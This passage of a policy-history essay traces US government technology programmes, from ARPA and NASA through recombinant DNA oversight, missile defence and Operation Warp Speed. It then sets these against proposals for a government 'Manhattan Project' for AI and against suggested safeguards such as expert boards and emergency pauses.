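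Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, objected that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy was asking for money to build facilities that the committee had never authorised. He also doubted that McElroy could create an operating agency without a statute. The House and Senate agreed on a law that authorised the secretary "or his designee" to carry out advanced research projects but did not name ARPA. McElroy signed the directive founding ARPA on 7 February, five days before the law took effect. He founded the agency on his own authority, but Congress funded it and gave its work a firmer legal basis, so it can be misleading to classify an institution as created by either executive action or Congress alone.

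ARPA, now called DARPA, first worked on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, according to the agency's page *ARPA Is Born*. It had no laboratories. It chose projects and usually had the military services sign and supervise the contracts. By mid-1959 it had about seventy professional staff, and its first full-year budget was half a billion dollars. Most of its first technical experts came from industry through a non-profit institute that could pay more than the government. Its director, Roy Johnson, gave up a $158,000 salary at General Electric for one of $18,000.

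For a few months ARPA was in effect the national space agency, since the law allowed it, for one year, to run any space project the president assigned to it. It had to manage rivalry between the military services. The Army had hired the electronics company RCA to design a reconnaissance satellite, and the Air Force, which had a rival design, objected. ARPA turned the Army's satellite into a weather satellite, and the engineers had to make its cameras less sharp to convince the Air Force that it was no longer meant for spying. The simpler cameras were lighter and more reliable. The satellite, TIROS I, flew under NASA in April 1960 and took 23,000 pictures in about two months.

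### Civilian or military space

Lyndon Johnson opened six weeks of hearings in November 1957. He then asked Eilene Galloway, a defence analyst at the Library of Congress, to set out the choices. According to NASA, she identified four: a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, NACA (the aeronautics committee founded in 1915), or ARPA.

Each of the existing agencies had a drawback. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the work because it was developing nuclear rocket engines, but most of a space programme had nothing to do with atomic energy. NACA had respected laboratories but mainly did research and had never run large projects. ARPA already had the space projects, but it was part of the Pentagon. According to NASA's account of the decision, the new organisation needed rocket and space engineers from the defence programmes as well as NACA's staff.

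Eisenhower and many leading scientists wanted a strictly civilian agency, according to DocsTeach's *Notes on NASA*. A civilian agency also suited the State Department, which wanted the United States to compete with the Soviet Union in space without seeming to extend the arms race there. In March 1958, the President's Science Advisory Committee published *Introduction to Outer Space*, which made the case for space in terms of knowledge and exploration. Eisenhower's foreword stressed the peaceful use of space.

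On 5 March 1958 Eisenhower ordered the Bureau of the Budget to immediately draft a bill for a new space agency, and he sent it to Congress on 2 April. In *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* (1958), Eisenhower wrote that any technologically advanced nation could now begin a practicable programme for exploring space. Under his plan the agency would absorb NACA and run the civilian programme, while the Defense Department would keep mainly military projects.

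The dispute was over who would decide which projects were military. The draft gave the civilian agency control of space research, except for work "peculiar to or primarily associated with weapons systems or military operations". Even for that work, it stated only that the agency "may" act with or for the Defense Department. Some officials read this as giving the civilian agency a veto.

ARPA's director, Roy Johnson, publicly attacked the wording. He told Congress that giving a civilian agency such a veto "could be disastrous", and that if the military wanted to send a man into space, it should not have to justify this to such an agency. Under questioning from Senator Johnson, he said he had not seen the bill until a day before it went to Congress. The White House was furious, but the director won the argument. The final act made the Defense Department responsible for weapons, military operations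 and any research needed for national defence. The government thus deliberately kept two space programmes, whereas it had given atomic energy to a single civilian commission twelve years earlier.

The other main dispute was about who should coordinate the two programmes. Eisenhower had proposed an advisory board of officials and outside experts, according to the space-history page *Eisenhower proposed the establishment of NASA*. Senators wanted a stronger body that could set policy. After the 4 July holiday, Senator Johnson met Eisenhower to settle the remaining differences. They agreed on a National Aeronautics and Space Council chaired by the president, which gave the senators a council without placing anyone between the president and the agencies.

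Eisenhower saw little need for the National Aeronautics and Space Council. In January 1960 he proposed abolishing it in his *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Amendments to the National Aeronautics and Space Act*. Congress kept the council, and in 1961 it made the vice president, Lyndon Johnson, the chairman.

The bill became law less than four months after Eisenhower's message, compared with ten months from Truman's request for an atomic energy law to his signature. The House passed the bill on 2 June 1958 and the Senate passed its version on 16 June, according to NASA. Congress approved the final text on 16 July, and Eisenhower signed it on 29 July. Galloway persuaded Congress to call the new body an "Administration" instead of an "Agency" so that it would have more authority to coordinate with other departments.

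NASA opened on 1 October 1958, less than a year after Sputnik, but most of it had existed before the launch in other organizations. It inherited its first employees, about 8,000 people, and three large laboratories from NACA. On opening day, Eisenhower ordered the Defense Department to transfer its scientific satellites and moon probes to NASA. The agency took over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in December, and in 1960 it received the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who had designed the V-2 missile during the war.

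ARPA lost most of its space projects, and its budget fell to just over $200 million by fiscal year 1961. Roy Johnson left disillusioned in late 1959. But the agency had also acquired research on missile defence, materials and the detection of nuclear tests, which kept it going through the 1960s. Later in that decade, its small computing programme began the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet.

### Schools and committees

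Both chambers of Congress created special committees on space in early 1958 and soon made them permanent. NASA therefore had legislators whose own status in Congress depended on space, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 reached many more people, providing about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to pass a general bill, partly because opponents feared that Washington would take control of local schools. After Sputnik, they could present such aid as a defence measure. Language teaching had only a loose connection to the Soviet launch, but few members of Congress wanted to vote against national security that year.

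### Apollo, the crash programme that came later

President John F. Kennedy proposed the moon programme three and a half years after Sputnik, although it is often treated as the American answer to that launch. Eisenhower had approved a project to put one astronaut into orbit but had declined to pay for a moon landing.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union made Yuri Gagarin the first person in space. Five days later CIA-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and were quickly defeated. On 20 April Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson whether any space project promised dramatic results "in which we could win". Von Braun replied that the United States had an excellent chance of being first to land a crew on the moon, because this required a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. The Soviet lead in existing rockets would therefore matter much less. On 25 May Kennedy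 asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade.

Kennedy chose the Moon landing for its effect on the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and his engineers worked backwards from that goal to a date and a budget. The physics was well understood, whereas in 1941 physicists were still arguing about how much uranium a bomb needed. The country lacked a large enough rocket, a spacecraft and experience of long flights.

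Apollo was a crash programme mainly because NASA overlapped stages of work that engineers would normally do in order. In November 1961 it hired North American Aviation to build the main spacecraft, seven months before it decided that the craft would stay in lunar orbit and send down a small separate lander. To save time, it also tested the Saturn V moon rocket with all three stages working on its first flight, instead of trying them one by one. NASA did not build competing systems for the landing, whereas Groves had built competing plants for uranium and plutonium.

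Apollo cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. Spending on it peaked in 1966 at about $3 billion, or 0.4 per cent of GDP. NASA's whole budget that year was about 4.4 per cent of federal spending, twice Apollo's share. Unlike the leaders of the Manhattan Project, NASA had to defend the programme's budget in public each year.

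Apollo's funding began to fall three years before the first moon landing in 1969. The large construction costs had ended, and the Vietnam War and new social programmes were competing for money. In 1970, Apollo received less than 60 per cent of its peak funding, and NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. The final crew came home in December 1972. NASA continued after Apollo ended, and by the mid-1970s it received about 1 per cent of federal spending.

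## Recombinant DNA, missile defence and Covid vaccines, 1974–2021

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California had put genes for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium *E. coli*, where the new DNA kept copying itself. A few laboratories were already moving genes between species, so nobody needed to forecast that biologists would soon be able to do it. Yet Congress never created an agency for genetic engineering. In 1984, by contrast, the Pentagon opened a large office for missile defences that even President Ronald Reagan, who wanted them, thought might take until the end of the century. In 2020 Covid vaccines were near, and the government did respond, but with a temporary programme.

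### Biologists pause their own experiments

Genetic engineering began with enzymes that cut DNA at specific points and leave "sticky" ends. Biologists can use those ends to join DNA from different organisms, then put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium. The biochemist Arthur Kornberg had given Congress some notice in 1968, when he told a Senate subcommittee that important developments in molecular biology were near fruition, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Johnson, 1982).

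The first warnings about recombinant DNA came from laboratory scientists. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. Many researchers in the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and did not take a microbiologist's usual precautions, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

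In June 1973, after hearing about Cohen and Boyer's work, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee acknowledged that it was acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

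The letter also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974.

Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall widespread consternation among scientists but say that everyone observed the moratorium. Szilard had much less success in 1939 when he urged physicists to keep their fission research secret. He was asking them to stop publishing it indefinitely, whereas Berg's group wanted a pause in some experiments and planned a meeting for early the next year. The biologists were also not working under the threat of a world war.

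### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed that most of the work should go ahead under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out.

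The conference also proposed a biological barrier by using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. Some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious microbes, still seemed too dangerous to try.

The NIH committee spent the rest of the year turning these principles into detailed rules. NIH director Donald Fredrickson was new to both the job and the subject. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he admits that in the autumn of 1975 he could not have explained the difference between guidelines and regulations. He soon had to learn it, because the choice determined who had to follow the rules. A regulation can bind anyone within an agency's legal authority, but the NIH guidelines were conditions of NIH funding.

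Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976, which some of the scientists resented, and issued the guidelines on 23 June. The guidelines assigned every permitted experiment both a physical and a biological containment level. For the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

At first the guidelines bound only NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to the work they funded. Private companies had no legal duty to follow them, although Johnson reports that most did. Universities had more reason to comply, since NIH could cut off their researchers' grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. The ethicist LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir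 that NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years.

### Why Congress did not create a regulator

In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several other communities with large universities held hearings on the research. In July Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to extend the NIH guidelines to all federal and private laboratories. A committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law. On 1 April 1977 Kennedy introduced a bill for President Jimmy Carter's administration, which was one of twelve bills on the subject in that Congress.

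Kennedy then rewrote the bill to create an independent commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists, with power to set safety standards and license laboratories. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, the Senate committee argued in its report that the health department was the wrong regulator because its own NIH financed much of the research. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission less than three years earlier, partly over the same kind of conflict of interest.

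A law seemed very likely that spring. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that federal legislation would eventually control the research, and wrote that the crucial questions were how broad and strict it would be.

Scientists organised against the Kennedy bill over the summer. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, objected that it would create an expensive and unnecessary bureaucracy and give lay people too much authority. He also argued that four years of experiments had shown that inserting DNA into bacteria either made them less harmful or left them no more harmful than before.

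New evidence strengthened this argument. In June about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Fredrickson later conceded that the biologists who wrote the 1976 guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infection. In September 1977 Kennedy put off action on his bill.

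Zimmerman, a subcommittee staff member, claimed in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that Congress, the White House, NIH and most scientists agreed that the NIH guidelines should apply to everyone. He thought vocal scientists had misunderstood administrative law and House members had overloaded the bills with amendments on procedure. He was promoting a replacement bill, so he had a reason to understate the disagreement.

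That replacement would have applied the guidelines to every laboratory for two years, with inspections and fines of $5,000. It would also have set up a commission to study the issue, but without power to regulate. Fredrickson endorsed the replacement. But universities wanted federal rules to override stricter local ones, and environmental groups did not. Harvard withdrew its support after an amendment softened the language on overriding local rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

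Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that the Kennedy legislation died in a House committee, partly because two chairmen disliked each other. The feud may explain the delay in 1977, but it cannot fully explain why the legislation failed. Johnson's record shows that a full committee in each chamber approved a major bill, including the House replacement in 1978, but neither bill reached a floor vote.

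The case for a regulator also weakened as each month of experiments without an accident made the danger seem smaller. In the radio dispute of 1926, by contrast, delay had increased the pressure on Congress because every new station made the interference worse. NIH loosened its rules in 1979 and again in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted work with *E. coli* K-12, which researchers used in about 80 per cent of their studies. Several states and local governments had passed rules of their own, according to Johnson, but there was still no federal statute.

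By 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, was proposing to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Eight years after Berg's committee asked for the pause in some experiments, many people believed that the early estimates of risk were too high, according to Johnson. But the committee could not have known this in 1974. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

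### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

The next dispute was about releasing engineered organisms outdoors. NIH approved a University of California plan to spray plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Opponents sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge blocked the experiment because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would review engineered drugs and foods, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture crops that might harm other plants. The framework was based on the view that any risk came from a particular product, not from the technique used to make it, so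 a new medicine needed the same kind of scrutiny however a company made it.

Officials had already tried this approach on a smaller scale. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the FDA and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the NIH guidelines to private research. Fredrickson called this helpful "in exploring an alternative to a new law".

Regulators did not apply the principle consistently. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that engineered plants still faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred ones, even when the latter probably contained unknown genetic changes.

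The government had needed a new agency to regulate radio, but it could influence most users of recombinant DNA through existing ones. NIH paid for their work, and the FDA decided whether companies could sell new medicines. If private investors had developed the technology without federal grants, Fredrickson would have had much less to bargain with.

### Missile defence before the weapons were near

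In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan asked American scientists for a system that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. He warned that the task might not be finished before the end of the century. He had given most of his administration little notice, and the main technical reviews came after the speech. One panel, led by the former NASA administrator James Fletcher, recommended a large research programme.

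In January 1984, Reagan signed a directive to begin that programme. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) that spring and had its director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, report directly to him. Like ARPA in 1958, the office began with a directive from the secretary and took over projects from the military services. Congress funded it each year, but usually with less than the president requested.

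The most ambitious proposals relied on directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so it might hit a missile in the few minutes while the missile's engines were still burning, before it released its warheads. The beam would have to deliver enough energy to damage a small moving target from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists, decided in November 1983 to study whether such weapons were feasible. Under Secretary of Defense Richard DeLauer endorsed an impartial study by a prestigious professional society in a letter that December, according to Physics Today. Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel, two leading laser physicists, chaired the study. The society's council hoped for an unclassified report by the autumn of 1985, but the review committee did not deliver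 it until April 1987.

The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* covered several kinds of laser and particle beam weapons. In an extract that the magazine The Scientist published as *APS*, the group said every candidate needed to improve by "two or more orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold, in power and beam quality. Beam quality matters because a powerful beam that spreads out heats a wide area only slightly. The group concluded that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work well enough and survive an attack.

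Supporters of the programme disputed this. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos laboratory raised ten technical objections, and the study's chairmen answered them point by point in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* accepted most of the physics but argued that the panel had underestimated the pace of research and that some of the technologies could be ready in less than ten years.

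The physicists' caution held up better. In February 2010, 23 years after the study, an American laser aircraft destroyed a short-range ballistic missile in a test. The Pentagon abandoned the aircraft soon afterwards because it would have had to fly too close to its targets.

The study left open whether every kind of missile defence was far off. According to Physics Today, George Pake, who headed the review committee, noted that the SDIO was by then emphasising a short-term strategy of kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. A physical interceptor does not need a powerful beam, but it must find and hit an object moving at several kilometres a second, possibly among decoys.

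The government spent roughly $30 billion on the initiative between 1984 and 1993, which even before adjusting for inflation is about what the Manhattan Project cost in 2025 dollars. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the SDIO had not deployed any defence against its missiles. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, put it under the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and made defence against shorter-range missiles its priority. It became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002.

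Reagan could start the missile defence programme without a technical breakthrough because he could point to a powerful rival and the Defense Department already did related research. The first payments were for experiments, so Congress could approve them without believing that a working shield was close. By 1993 the programme had contracts, staff and supporters, which made it easier for Aspin to redirect than to close.

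### How Operation Warp Speed worked

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Researchers had already studied vaccines against two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and knew that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a promising target. The company Moderna and NIH began testing a vaccine in people on 16 March, nine weeks after the sequence appeared. Specialists therefore had good evidence that a vaccine might be near, though they did not know which design would protect people or whether any company could make enough doses.

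President Donald Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran the programme together, using money that Congress had approved for the pandemic response. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna, who ran the Army's supply command, led operations. They drew on NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a health department office that already paid companies to develop emergency medicines. The FDA still decided whether the vaccines were safe and effective.

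The programme backed six main vaccine candidates, two for each of three methods. Messenger RNA vaccines give cells temporary instructions for making the spike protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself, which manufacturers make with recombinant DNA. The programme used several methods in case one failed, just as Groves had pursued several routes to the bomb.

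| Developer | Method | Federal commitment by mid-August 2020 | FDA emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $2.5 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.5 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
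| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | None |

These commitments come to about $10.8 billion, and later purchases added billions more. Most of the money reduced the companies' commercial risk. A manufacturer normally waits for trial results before paying for large-scale production, because it must discard the product if the trial fails. Under Warp Speed, companies began production during the trials, often at government expense. This approach, called manufacturing at risk, could waste money but did not require giving anyone an unproven vaccine outside a trial.

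Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. The purchase contract guaranteed Pfizer a buyer but left it to bear the cost of failure. Its vaccine was the first to win authorisation, which suggests that at least one large company could move quickly without a development subsidy. Smaller firms such as Moderna and Novavax had less money and would have found it harder to build capacity for a product that might fail.

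The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the work in February 2021. It found that some companies had run animal studies at the same time as human trials, overlapped trial phases, or relied on data from other vaccines that used the same method. But all of them had collected early safety and immune-response data from a small group before starting large trials.

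The GAO also reported that the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories. By December 2020, the government had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts, so suppliers had to fill those orders first. The Defense Department also lent 16 people to two manufacturing sites as quality-control staff until permanent workers arrived. Groves had relied on similar priority ratings for copper and steel, but the Army did not own the vaccine factories or control the designs.

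Development went better than the start of vaccination. The GAO reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. Warp Speed had planned deliveries to the states in detail but left most of the work of giving injections to state health departments. Congress did not approve large sums to help them do this until late December.

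President Joe Biden's administration dropped the name "Warp Speed" in January 2021 and replaced Slaoui with David Kessler, a former head of the FDA. The operation continued as the Countermeasures Acceleration Group. The agreement between the two departments expired on 31 December 2021, and the health department took over the remaining work. Closing the partnership was much simpler than disbanding the Manhattan District, because private companies owned the vaccines and most of the factories, and the agencies that had supplied the staff and money still existed.

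## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI, 2017–2026

Writers and officials have used the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for three very different arrangements: a government-led laboratory, large contracts with private companies, and a programme that uses AI in scientific research. The comparison with the bomb began more modestly in AI policy, as one case in a study of several technologies.

### Allen and Chan's four cases

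In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and what lessons it could apply to AI. They assessed these cases against goals such as preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing the risk of catastrophe, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. They also considered how the government had dealt with commercial interests.

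Comparing four technologies makes people less likely to assume that the government must own the next one. The federal government owned the atomic bomb, but it bought aircraft from private manufacturers and influenced genetic engineers mainly through research grants. The government's goals for a technology can also conflict, as they did when the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe.

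By 2024 the best-known argument about AI and the state relied much more heavily on the atomic bomb.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wider public in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work. He set out his argument in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*.

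He first expected progress that anyone could see. By 2025 or 2026, AI would be better than people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would begin widely automating software engineering and other office work.

He predicted that this progress would gradually convince scientists, executives and officials that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration could speed this up, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. So could the discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated the leading American AI companies. He expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

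In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the government finally takes charge sometime between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without nationalisation. The government might form a joint venture with AI and cloud companies, or deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

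He gave several reasons why officials would want control. He thought no private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also thought that a chief executive should not command what would be the world's most powerful weapon, and that competition would push companies to neglect safety. In his view, regulation would be too slow if the situation changed every week. But he was not confident that a government project would be competent.

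Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he called "not normative, but descriptive," was that the project was coming whether or not it was a good idea. But he also called it the only sane option and argued that the government should start early. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reads him as both calling for the project and expecting it, which seems fair.

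His historical evidence is weaker than his confidence suggests. He wrote that the Manhattan Project began once a majority of scientists believed a bomb was close, and that the American committee ignored a British conclusion of March 1941 until December. In fact, the MAUD Committee did not finish its report until July 1941, and Bush took its findings to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt acted on the advice of a few people he trusted, without waiting for a majority of physicists to agree. If 1941 is a guide, a president could take over AI development well before most experts agreed that AGI was near, or could ignore a majority if no one like Bush spoke for it.

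Aschenbrenner's other example was Covid. In early March 2020 few officials seemed worried, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. That shows how fast Congress can spend in an emergency, but most of the money supported households, businesses and public services. Operation Warp Speed, the programme that developed a technology, cost a small fraction as much.

He did not want to copy everything about the bomb project. He thought Congress should know about an AGI project and suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

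*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on an internet forum, objects that AGI may become a component of thousands of products, in which case a government could keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry. The dispute is unsettled because the period Aschenbrenner gave for a takeover runs to 2028. The White House task force announced in October 2026 is a far smaller step than he predicted.

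### What the China commission recommended

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members approved the report, which is dated 19 November 2024.

Under the recommendation, Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that requires suppliers to fill defence orders first. Groves used his AAA rating in much the same way to get scarce materials.

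The text does not mention a government laboratory, a secret site or a merger of companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, confirmed in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry.

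DuPont and Union Carbide did much of the work on the bomb, as Kuiken said, but the government owned the plants they ran and everything the plants produced. The recommendation leaves open who would own an AGI system that a company built with federal money. Ownership matters more for AI than it did for uranium, because AI companies already have their own models and many other customers.

The evidence in the Commission's report also differed from Bush's in 1941. Its technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), found that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind the world leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. These findings cover the AI industry in general, not how close either country was to AGI.

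The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report on the day it appeared, in an article titled *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He noted that the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages recommending a race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found no evidence in the report that it was. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, and he thought its targets looked like ordinary industrial policy.

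Lovely also found the Commission's definition of AGI inconsistent. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they would surpass the best human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first part and fail the second. The managers of a crash programme need to know when they have succeeded, and they could not tell from this definition.

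Kuiken offered a different justification in February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with the quality of its models. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1940. But they had calculated how a bomb could work, whereas Kuiken's argument would support a crash programme in almost any technology that a secretive rival might be pursuing.

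USCC's research paper *Two Loops* (2026) refers back to the Commission's 2024 definition of AGI. It also warns that even if American controls on chips for training succeed, China could gain an advantage by using openly available AI models in its factories and collecting the data they generate. The United States would not directly prevent this by reaching AGI first.

### An Apollo programme instead

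Matt Chessen, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accepted that the United States should lead in AGI but disliked the Commission's model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they proposed a public, civilian programme like Apollo.

Their main reason was that a secret military project would make people distrust AI. People adopt a technology, they argued, when they understand its risks and think the benefits are greater. They thought nuclear power had suffered lasting harm from its origins in weapons. They also argued that the bomb had one use, while AGI would have many, so the country that applied it most widely would gain more than one that merely invented it first.

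Chessen and Martell also worried that a Manhattan-style race would suit China. Training larger models takes enormous amounts of electricity and construction, and China was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. China could also partly make up for its lack of the best chips by using more older chips.

Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for research into methods that companies were neglecting. It would also fund safety research, shared data and new power stations, and use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

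Much of this resembles the National Defense Education Act more than Apollo, which had one target and a deadline. Kennedy also chose the moon because it was a race the United States could win, so calling an AI programme an Apollo project would not by itself make it less of a race. Apollo does support their case for openness, since NASA ran it in public.

### A Warp Speed for AI

Operation Warp Speed suggests a third model, in which companies keep the technology and the government reduces their risk. For AI, the government could back several developers, promise to buy systems that meet a standard, and help them obtain chips and electricity. The contracts and priority ratings that the Commission proposed are closer to this model than to the Army's wartime factories, even though the Commission named its proposal after the Manhattan Project.

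In 2020 the government knew it wanted to buy a vaccine, and the FDA, which was not competing to make one, judged whether each candidate worked. A programme to buy AGI would first have to settle what counted as success and who would judge it.

Leading AI companies also need less of the kind of federal money that let vaccine makers start manufacturing before approval, because they already spend heavily ahead of demand. The New Atlantis puts the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre project, at roughly $100 billion. That is about 0.4 per cent of today's GDP, the share that both the Manhattan Project and Apollo reached at their peaks. Federal money might therefore make more difference in areas with less commercial appeal, such as protecting models from foreign spies or testing them for dangerous abilities.

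### Safeguards for a centralised project

None of these models covers how a government would stop its own AGI project if the project became dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes up that problem in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She asks what would make such a project safer, and takes no position on whether the government should bring AGI development under its direct control.

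Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act as one possible legal route. It lets the president control the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. If a president gave most of the available computing power to a government project, other developers might be unable to train the largest models, even without being formally nationalised. She notes that lawyers dispute how far this could go, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

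Her most important safeguard is a board of technical experts with binding authority over the project's main decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an AI system wider permissions. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe. Both technical staff and senior leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

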